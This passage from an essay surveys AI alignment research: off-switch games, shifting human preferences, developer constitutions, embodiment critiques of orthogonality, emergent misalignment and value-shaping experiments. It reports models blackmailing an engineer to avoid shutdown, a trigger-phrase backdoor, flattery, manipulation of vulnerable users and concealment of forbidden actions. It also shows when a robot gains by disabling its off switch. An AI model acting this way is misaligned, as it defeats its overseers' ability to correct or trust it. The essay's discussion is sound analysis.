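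Russell and three colleagues put the idea into mathematical form three years before the book, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the two act. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

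Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the robot has a fixed objective of getting the human what she wants, whatever that turns out to be. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Second, the human knows that the robot is learning, so she has a reason to teach it.

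In their example, the human makes two items of stationery, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot, starting with no knowledge of her tastes, would infer that she prefers staples, but not that the preference is slight, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

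Teaching of this kind makes behaviour more informative, but the robot still has to interpret the lesson correctly. If it takes one of each as a sign that she was distracted, it won't learn what she meant to teach.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, examines whether a robot of this kind would let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, because it achieves nothing while off. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch.

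Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot does not.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 8 |
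| Defer to a human who errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 8 − 12e |

Although the action is probably good, deferring to a perfect human judge is worth twice as much as acting, because the human stops the action in the cases where it is bad. The robot defers because the human's decision carries information about the objective they share, so nobody has to program obedience into it separately.

The result depends on the human's judgement. If she blocks good actions and allows bad ones at rate e, deferring is worth 8 − 12e and acting is worth 4, so deferring is better only when e is below one third. At a rate of one half, her decisions are no better than chance and deferring is worth only 2, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. This is sometimes what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone, and should not offer the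 toddler an off switch.

A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it is sure the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − e), where e is the human's error rate, so deferring is worse if the human ever errs. If it is sure the action is worth −20, it can switch itself off. Near-certainty has almost the same effect. If the robot is 99% sure the action is worth +10 rather than −20, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is better only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time.

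Later versions of the game relax its assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises it to robots that cannot assume the human is rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a signal about her preferences, and the robot uses a learned model to estimate them. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch enabled only if it is uncertain. The practical advice is to avoid learned models that ignore their own uncertainty, as these could lead the robot to disable its switch.

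However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too much uncertainty becomes useless, and that this problem worsens as the number of actions it can choose from grows. The robot does the most good when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. They also acknowledge that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If it had others, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

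Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have made the related objection that as a robot learns, it becomes more certain of its objective and so loses its reason to defer. That is harmless if it has learned the right objective. But people want an off switch mainly in case the robot has confidently learned the wrong one, and then uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let them switch it off.

### When the person changes

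The formal definition of the assistance game describes the human's reward parameters as "static". They are drawn at random before the game starts, and nothing that happens afterwards can change them. The robot is uncertain about the objective, but the objective is as fixed as in the standard model.

Russell knows that people's objectives are not fixed. *AI and uncertainty* quotes him as saying, "We are not born with fixed reward functions," and he lists changing preferences among the open problems for his approach. He asks how a machine should decide on behalf of someone whose preferences will change, and how to avoid giving machines a reason to make people's preferences easier to satisfy.

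*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, with Russell as a co-author, adds a variable for the person's "cognitive state" to the usual model. This state includes everything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change it as well as the outside world, and the person can score the same event differently depending on their state.

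Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. The original Bob scores each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at +100. If the system does nothing, he reverts. Suppose the system shows him a conspiracy theory every day for ten days, and that doing nothing throughout scores 0.

| Whose judgement counts | Calculation | Score | What the system should do |
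|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × (−100) | −1,000 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is each day | −100 + 9 × 100 | +800 | Show conspiracies |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 | +1,000 | Show conspiracies |

Most people will side with the original Bob. But suppose instead that Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, and the system can show him evidence that changes his mind. He hates this at first but is later glad of it. The numbers in the table could be the same, but now most people will side with the later Bob. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to determine which objective is right. Someone also has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate.

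They compared eight possible objectives.

| The system should maximise | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The score the person gives at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The score the person would give at the end | Leaves the system free to influence people, since earlier selves have no say |
| The score by the person's initial standards | Can lock in views that the person would have outgrown |
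| The score by the standards the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving those standards, and can still reward harmful influence |
| The score at each moment, with no influence on how the person changes | Often leaves doing nothing as the only choice |
| The score for the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and some manipulation works in one step |
| The score by one "correct" set of standards | Somebody has to choose the standards |
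| An improvement that every possible self accepts | Often leaves doing nothing as the only choice |

A system can have a reason to change a person's preferences even when it follows only their initial standards, which seem the safest of these because the system then ignores later preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that follows his initial standards pushes him to become one. Becoming a poet changes what he wants and he comes to dislike it, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

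Planning for shorter periods doesn't reliably help either. Bob would be safe from a system that planned only two days ahead, since the first day's −100 cancels the second day's +100. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately, and a system must plan further ahead to account for users losing trust in it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring planning over longer periods.

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a system to influence people, as a teacher or therapist does, as long as no possible version of the person would prefer that the system had never acted. In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing, because the original Bob objects to the conspiracies. In the reversed story, where he starts out believing them, the same rule would forbid the system from talking him out of them. Each of the eight objectives therefore either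 rewards some influence that people would not want or risks making the system too cautious to be useful.

These small invented cases prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often will. But the difficulty remains even when the system knows exactly how people change, as Carroll and colleagues assumed. Several of the objectives also need a baseline, the person someone would have become without the system. That will be hard to estimate for people who have used chatbots since childhood.

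Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and children whose preferences change, even without a theory of which preferences count. They suggest aiming for acceptable compromises rather than a single best answer. This is reasonable, but a chatbot can influence hundreds of millions of people, far more than a friend can.

### A target that moves with the system

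Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for the problem that arises when an AI system changes the values by which people will later judge it. His example is that living with AI systems may gradually make people more willing to let machines act on their own. A system that took a lot of initiative might then count as aligned partly because earlier systems had gotten people used to machines acting that way.

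This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose users initially want 20 units of flattery from a chatbot, and each unit they receive makes them want half a unit more. The developer trains the chatbot to give 20. Users then want 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30, so the developer retrains it to give 30. Users then want 35, then 37.5, and the amount eventually settles at 40. At each step the developer gives users what they just asked for, but they end up with twice as much flattery as they originally wanted.

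The example also connects this objection to Hadamard's stability condition. If each unit of flattery makes users want 0.9 of a unit more, the process settles at 200, and starting from 21 instead of 20 moves the end point to 210. A small difference in the data grows tenfold, which makes the problem ill-conditioned but still well-posed. If each unit makes them want a whole unit more, the process never settles, and no target exists. So whether shifting values make alignment ill-posed depends on how strongly the system influences people, which researchers can try to measure.

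Chatbots can change people's opinions. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. The models moved people towards the positions they argued for, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A 2024 study by Costello and colleagues resembles Bob's reversed story. Americans had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

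In both studies the researchers had told the models to persuade, but training can also produce influence that nobody asked for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the users who were vulnerable to it and behave normally with the rest, even when only 2% were vulnerable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people excessively. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

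These results support parts of Großmann's claim, namely that models can shift people's beliefs and that training on approval can reward them for doing so. The results do not show the full loop, in which AI systems cause a population's values to drift and developers then train new systems on the drifted values. That is much harder to establish, because values also change for other reasons and there are fewer and fewer people who don't use AI systems to compare with.

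### Contracts that leave gaps

Economists have long studied incomplete contracts, which don't cover every situation that could arise. A contract to build a house, for example, does not cover what to do if the workers find a Roman mosaic under the garden. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the off-switch paper, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that a reward function is an incomplete contract. They considered a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path because the reward function doesn't account for vases. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because the worker knows what the employer, or if necessary a court, would say about breaking it.

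*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-authored, applies the argument to language models. A developer who rewards a model for avoiding "harmful bias" has not said what counts as harmful or as bias, and the answer varies with the setting. Suggesting a bar for the evening may be helpful in one country and badly wrong in another. Stańczak and colleagues want developers to draw on the ways societies handle such gaps, including social norms, methods of fair allocation and outside oversight. They see the gaps partly as an opportunity for the people affected to help decide how to fill them.

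This is a good reply to anyone who thinks alignment requires a complete objective, since people cooperate under incomplete agreements all the time. The parties to a contract can also renegotiate when circumstances change. Many legal systems have a doctrine of undue influence, under which a court can set aside an agreement if one party obtained it by exploiting power over the other. Judges have no formula for telling persuasion from exploitation, but they decide case by case. Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives could not replace that kind of judgement.

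The analogy is weaker for the machine. Workers go around the vase partly because they want to keep their jobs, but a robot, as Russell notes, has no interests of its own. Stańczak and colleagues describe a language model as accepting or rejecting a contract, but by rejection they mean only that the model does not converge on the desired output. Courts and employers therefore can't motivate a model as they motivate a worker. Developers have to train it to behave as though it understood what people expect, and institutions have to put pressure on the developers.

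### From an objective to a document

Large developers have moved towards something like an incomplete contract. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution far longer than its 2022 list of principles. It explains why the company wants the behaviour it describes and mostly relies on the model's judgement, but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic expects to revise the document and says parts of it will probably look wrong in retrospect.

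OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, relies more on rules. It ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. But many of the behaviours it describes are defaults that businesses or users can change, and OpenAI wants its models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. Neither company's document gives the model a quantity to maximise.

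Anthropic's constitution also treats influence differently from the eight objectives. The company wants its model to avoid influencing people in ways the model wouldn't be comfortable telling them about. This tests how the system influences someone, so it doesn't require a choice between the earlier and the later Bob. A system that secretly fed him conspiracy theories to keep him engaged would fail, even if he was pleased afterwards, while one that argued honestly against them would pass. But the test also permits one system to make the same honest arguments to a large share of the population, which can shift a society's values. Anthropic further wants the model to encourage only the kinds of reliance that people would endorse on reflection, which again gives the most weight to the judgement of one version of the person.

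Anthropic's position on human control differs from the one in the off-switch game, where the robot defers because it is uncertain and stops deferring when it is confident enough. Anthropic asks its model not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident, and does not want this to depend on the model's doubts about its own judgement, because training may have given the model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model. This addresses MIRI's objection, since the commitment is meant to hold even when the model is certain. However, it gives up the main attraction of the off-switch game, which was that deference followed from the objective itself. Training now has to instil deference separately, and whether such training carries over to new situations has to be tested experimentally.

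Developers also have to turn the documents into examples and scores, and training then pushes the system towards higher scores, just as in the standard model. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the objective that uses the person's final standards, because raters judge an answer after they have read it. An answer that flatters or misleads the rater can therefore earn a higher score than a better one. If developers replace the human rater with a model and a constitution, the system still learns to give whatever answers score highly, which can include answers that mislead the model.

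That does not mean that the finished model pursues the score, or any single objective. Training changes the model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs, but this does not settle what the model ends up aiming at, if anything. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk from 2024, Russell himself said that large language models do not optimise a fixed objective, because developers train them to imitate people. He thought this was worse, because people have goals, and a system that imitates them may acquire those goals and pursue them for itself. As an example, he mentioned chatbots that had tried to persuade users to marry them. This is weak evidence of a goal, since a chatbot could do this just by continuing a familiar kind of story. The newer reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is also much closer to the standard model than imitation is.

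Assistance games have had less influence on commercial systems than Russell's criticism has. In the same talk, he reported progress with assistants that work out what a player is trying to build in Minecraft and help build it, but said they were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

Russell's objection exposed a gap that developers now acknowledge. They no longer write as though they could state everything people want in advance, and their documents openly leave room for judgement and revision. They have been slower to drop the assumption that people's values stay fixed while a system learns them. A developer can update its document and train a new model, but by then the users whose reactions guide the update have spent months with the old one. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not help someone whom a system has already changed, because that person may ask for more of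 the same. In the flattery example, retraining the chatbot more often would only have brought users to 40 sooner.

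## Whether goals need a living body

Some critics doubt that a program can have goals, no matter how people train it. They argue that living things have goals because they need to stay alive, and they ask what could replace that need in a machine. Some conclude that machines have no goals of their own, so there is nothing to align. Others start from nearly the same premise but conclude that a truly intelligent machine would have to acquire values like ours, so it would already be more or less aligned.

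### Minds with bodies

Early AI research mostly treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. A program held a description of its situation, searched through the possible moves and picked one. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized this view from 1965 onwards, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people usually cope with a situation through skill rather than by following rules, and that they notice what matters in it because they have bodies and needs. Someone fetching a chair from a room does not first list every object there and eliminate the irrelevant ones. Rules could not pick out what matters either, because people would need further rules for when to apply each one.

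Dreyfus was right that researchers would struggle to write common sense down as rules. Today's language models have a good deal of common sense, but they learned it from examples. He was a worse judge of what computers could do without a body. He belittled computer chess in 1965 and lost to a chess program in 1967.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed robots based on a similar criticism. From the mid-1980s he built their control systems in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors fairly directly, without a central map of the surroundings. These robots got around cluttered rooms faster than earlier ones that planned every step from an internal model.

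Embodied cognition, the research programme that grew out of such work, studies thinking as something that a brain, a body and an environment do together. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of leeches. When researchers cut a leech's nervous system off from the normal feedback of water, the nerve cells that drive swimming fire too slowly for the leech to swim. Cruz admits that other well-known results have failed to replicate, including the finding that holding a pencil in the mouth changes people's mood.

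Enactive cognition, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in 1991, is a stronger view. It holds that a living thing's needs determine what it experiences, rather than only how it thinks about a ready-made world. Sugar, for instance, is food only for an organism that can live on it.

### The thesis the critics reject

Most of these critics argue against the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. On this view, a brilliant machine could have counting the grains of sand on an island as its only final goal.

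Bostrom allows some exceptions. A system with very little memory could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also allows that there may be moral truths that any fully rational being would act on, but intelligence in his sense does not require full rationality. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning, which would make him intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

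The thesis is about what is possible. It does not show which goals training is likely to produce, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a goal of one's choice is easy in practice. Stuart Armstrong, who later wrote the paper about the poker hand, defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He argued that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, and that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very wide range of goals. He then extended the second point to any superintelligence that people could build. Since this too is a claim about what people could build, a critic can accept all of it and still expect real machines to turn out well, as Cruz does.

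### No life, no goals

A living cell makes itself. Its metabolism produces proteins and the material for membranes, the membranes control what enters and leaves, and the conditions inside let new proteins fold into the shapes metabolism needs. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that goals come from autopoiesis. A cell has to keep working to exist, so some things are good for it and others bad, and it has the goal of continuing to exist without anyone assigning it. A program does not have to do anything to persist. People can store it, erase it and load it again, and it will run as well as before.

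Jaeger adds two differences. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs, but in a cell the genes code for the enzymes that read and copy them. And a program works in what he calls a small world, where somebody has fixed the variables and the rules. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and most problems are not defined in advance, so an organism must first work out what is relevant. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because a search for what is relevant has to be limited to the relevant possibilities before it can start. A bacterium avoids this problem because evolution has equipped it to tell nutrients from toxins.

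He concludes that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything", and that an unaligned, autonomous general intelligence is extremely unlikely with present kinds of computing. He argues that people should worry instead about what narrow AI does to human behaviour.

Part of this conclusion follows from a definition. Jaeger lists seven features of general intelligence and says algorithms can have only three of them: reasoning, problem solving and learning. One of the other four is setting one's own goals, which he reserves for systems that maintain themselves. Another is dealing with ambiguity, where his prediction has held up poorly, since current models routinely work from vague instructions. Jaeger could call this mimicry, but mimicry often achieves the same result, as when a program that mimics a programmer well enough produces code that runs.

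In *The Value Alignment Problem*, Bruiger (2021) uses the same biology to reject orthogonality. On this view, a true agent maintains itself, so survival is the one final goal that all its other goals serve, and it could not have counting sand as its final goal. A system that does not maintain itself is a tool with its programmers' goals. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would take over the internet to improve its chess only if someone ordered it to, and that would be "an insane human decision, not Deep Blue's".

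The claim about agents is doubtful even for animals, since many die for their offspring, and people die for their convictions. It is also not reassuring, because Bruiger thinks it may be impossible to control an agent more intelligent than oneself and advises against building one.

The claim about tools has fared worse. Bruiger expected that a machine without a concept of its own existence would protect itself only if told to. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional office scenarios, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, although nobody had told them to protect themselves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in Claude, Anthropic's own model. They think Claude took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters tend to in such stories. If so, Bruiger was right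 that nothing like a survival instinct was at work, but the blackmail happened anyway. Bruiger did concede that the matter becomes "tricky" when the program is unknown, for example because it is a neural network, as every large language model is.

These cases support what philosophers call a functional reply, which leaves open whether a machine really wants anything. If a system reliably finds ways to bring about some result despite obstacles, people have to make sure that the result is acceptable. Bostrom anticipated this point when he warned that a system may fall short of philosophers' standards for rationality and still be very powerful.

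Jaeger also pointed out that software can affect the world only by influencing its users or through equipment that people connect to it, but people now connect it to a great deal of equipment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems, none of which has a metabolism, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

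Melanie Mitchell has moved closer to Jaeger's view of present systems since her 2022 column. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she wrote that a language model has no body, no conception of itself and "no self-generated desires or motivations". She discusses with some sympathy the proposal to regard AI as a cultural and social technology, like writing, libraries, markets or bureaucracy. She rightly warns that the choice of metaphor matters, because lawmakers who think of AI as a tool will regulate it like a medical device, while those who see a rogue agent may want to limit computing power. But the example of bureaucracy supports the functional reply. A bureaucracy has no body or desires apart from those of the people in it, yet it can pursue a target that none of them cares about, and controlling bureaucracies is a long-standing political problem.

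The view that goals need a living body isn't necessarily reassuring. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees that only living things have agency in the full sense, but fears that engineers will accidentally create it in machines with little intelligence. A robot that gathered its own energy and built its own replacements could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive species that has done great damage without any intelligence. He proposes engineering standards that forbid machines from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings. The biologist Michael Levin, in *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, thinks that even simple systems show motivations that their makers did not put there. He cites a study of sorting programs in which each number in a list moved itself, and different numbers followed different sorting rules. Numbers with the same rule tended to cluster for a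 while, although no rule mentioned this. It is debatable whether this counts as motivation, and Levin calls his wider theory controversial.

The lack of a living body therefore makes a machine less likely to fight for its life because it cares about living, but it doesn't make harmful behaviour unlikely. The argument from biology no longer gives a reason to think that there is nothing to align. Its opponents still face a difficulty, because aligning behaviour includes behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, and to predict that, developers need some idea of what inside the system produces it.

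### Intelligence that brings its values with it

Cruz grants that a superintelligent sand-counter is logically possible, but thinks that only people who picture minds without bodies would expect one. He argues that a machine that can cope with the open-ended world will need a body, and will therefore face the same conditions we do. It will compete for limited resources, benefit from cooperating, and depend on tools, knowledge and culture that others have built. Cruz thinks these conditions gave rise to human morality, so they should give rise to something similar in machines. He expects AI systems to vary in their values no more than people do.

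That is less comforting than he intends, because human values include those of tyrants. Agents facing the same problem can also reach different answers. When two agents need the same resource, Cruz's own list of possible outcomes includes open conflict and deception as well as sharing. Cooperation is most useful between parties that need each other, and a machine might come to need people very little.

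Cruz calls dogs the most intelligent animals after humans, in the sense that matters here, because they fit so well into our social world. Dogs are indeed well aligned with people. Wolves are less so, though they also have bodies, live with the same scarcity and depend on cooperation. Dogs differ because people bred them for thousands of years, keeping the ones they could live with. That history seems to support alignment work more than it undermines it.

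He also answers that a machine with goals too alien to ours "will not seem like intelligence to us". This protects the theory by defining intelligence to exclude such machines, but a machine that seized power would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent.

Cannon makes a more careful proposal in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. In the stories that worry people, a machine solves the problem it was given, but not in the relevant way, for example by removing humanity to stop climate change. Researchers usually try to state the problem better, but Cannon would instead make the machine a being to which the right things are relevant. Cannon argues that what a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which depends on the kind of being it is, so similar beings should have similar values. Cannon concludes that an aligned AI should have a body,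 live in a natural and social environment, extend its reach through tools, and have to keep itself alive.

Cannon concedes that this guarantees nothing, since human beings are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons. Making a machine more like a person also takes away some of the advantages of a tireless machine. Bruiger most wants to avoid the last requirement, that the machine must keep itself alive, because such a machine has its own reason to resist being switched off.

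The emphasis on relevance was sound, but much of the ability to judge what is relevant has turned out not to require a body. When someone asks a current chatbot for ideas about climate change, it does not suggest removing people, because it learned from human writing what people leave unsaid in such requests. This does not show whether it will act on that knowledge when it has a task to finish.

### Six thousand pieces of bad code

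One way to test whether capability brings good values is to see how easily a capable model's apparent values change. Betley and colleagues did this, at first by accident, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or AI.

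The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or recommended something dangerous to the bored user. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

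In a further experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. The broad misbehaviour did not appear, so the code alone was not responsible. The misbehaviour seems to arise when the code implies that the assistant is willing to harm someone who trusts it. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model seemed normal until someone used the phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

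A training run this short leaves most of what a model knows in place. After training on the bad code, GPT-4o was roughly as capable as before but much more likely to express ill will toward people. This is a modest practical example of orthogonality. If Cruz objected that GPT-4o has no body and so was never the kind of machine he meant, his argument would give no reassurance about the systems companies are building.

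The experiment also fits poorly with a simple reading of orthogonality. If goals could vary freely in practice, training a model on insecure code should have made it write insecure code and left it otherwise unchanged. Instead, many dispositions changed together. Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern of activity inside such models that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and showed that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore the original behaviour. Models seem to have learned from human writing which traits go together in a character, so changing one changes the others. Developers therefore have less precise control than Bostrom's two-axis graph might suggest, but also some hope that good traits spread in the same way.

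### Whether models have preferences of their own

Answers to eight questions do not show that a model has a stable set of values. Mazeika and colleagues looked for one in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They drew up 500 possible outcomes, from gifts of money to deaths, and had language models choose between them two at a time. To each outcome they fitted an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing A over B is then

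P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models also rarely had circular preferences, and in the largest these made up less than 1% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow, including some that nobody intended. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

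A moderate lean in simple choices can produce a shocking exchange rate of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives grows with the logarithm of N, as in a × ln(N) + b. Suppose that a is 0.5 for both countries, b is 1.15 higher for Japan, and all the spreads are 1. Saving one Japanese life then has the same utility as saving ten American lives, because 0.5 × ln(10) is about 1.15. But in a choice between one Japanese life and one American life, the model would be expected to choose the Japanese life only 79% of the time.

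Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such tests measure a property of the model. They examined studies that use questionnaires to find out which culture's values a model shares. Changes in question format that should not have mattered altered the answers. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others, and instructions to answer from a culture's point of view worked erratically. They also re-examined the finding about the value of lives in different countries and showed that it depends on forcing the model to choose. The result looked very different when the model could say that it had no preference.

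Both findings can be true. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over many answers and both orders of presentation, and an average can be consistent even when single answers are not. But an agent acts on one prompt, worded one way, so the average may predict its behavior poorly. The instability of single answers is equally a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that current models pursue a hidden, coherent goal and any developer who takes good answers to a questionnaire as proof of good values.

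### Inserting goals or growing them

In a Quanta Magazine column, Mitchell disputes the idea that a superintelligent machine would have no goals until people inserted some. She sees no support for this in psychology or neuroscience. In humans, at least, intelligence is closely connected to values, a sense of self and a culture, so she thinks it much more likely that a machine's goals would "have to develop, like ours", through a social and cultural upbringing.

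In one sense, anyone can now give an AI agent a goal by typing a task into a prompt, and the agent will work on it. But the task lasts only until the agent finishes it, and, as Russell warned, it leaves out much of what people care about.

The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* are a more serious test, because they compare different ways of giving a model lasting dispositions. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of further training, then put it in three fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

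| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone achieved little, and adding the reasons helped far more. The last row is the most surprising, because in those conversations the assistant helps a user think through a difficult decision and doesn't have to resist any temptation itself. A model drafted the answers and then rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate rose to 19%.

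In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Training on dilemmas like those in the test also improved the test score, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A developer who relied on that method would have made the test unreliable without making the model much safer.

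All this supports Mitchell on one point. Explaining reasons and telling stories is more like upbringing than like setting a parameter, and it worked better than drilling the right response. But the model had no body or childhood, and the developer wrote the stories and could start again whenever the result was poor. Goals, or something that functions like them, do form through training, and they do not seem to require a living body or a childhood.

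It is less clear how reliably anyone can steer that process. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful attempt using midtraining, which means feeding a model extra documents after most of its pretraining and before the later stages. The documents portrayed AI as either misaligned or aligned. The misaligned ones made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests with chats and agents, the choice of documents made no substantial difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show that training a model on stories about aligned AI does not reliably make it aligned.

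In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic's encouraging results, Lindsey, who works there, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, most of whose first attempts also failed to carry over. Much alignment training does not generalise well, and so far developers find out which does mainly by trying it.

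Mitchell's objection to inserted goals therefore exposed a gap in the habit of discussing alignment as if the only difficulty were choosing the right objective. Bostrom's thesis doesn't share this gap, since it includes no claim that giving a machine a goal would be easy. If developers only partly control how goals form, alignment is harder than such discussions suggest, but that is no reason to think the problem is ill-posed.

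Her stronger claim was that nobody can even define the problem without a theory of intelligence. Kutasov and colleagues had no such theory, but they defined a version of the problem well enough to measure it and reduced the rate of blackmail. Similarly, the British navy largely rid its ships of scurvy with lemon juice more than a century before anyone identified vitamin C. But in the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy returned on some polar expeditions that relied on the new juice. The navy didn't know what made its cure work, so it couldn't tell which changes were safe. A developer who moves a successful training method to a new model has much the same problem.

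## Whether the problem is premature or imaginary

Many machine learning practitioners used to dismiss worries about alignment by saying that the dangerous machine did not exist. Some meant that it was too early to work on the problem, and others meant that nobody would ever build a machine like the one in the warnings. If researchers can find and measure misaligned behaviour in existing systems, the problem is no longer premature, but it could still differ a good deal from the one people warned about.

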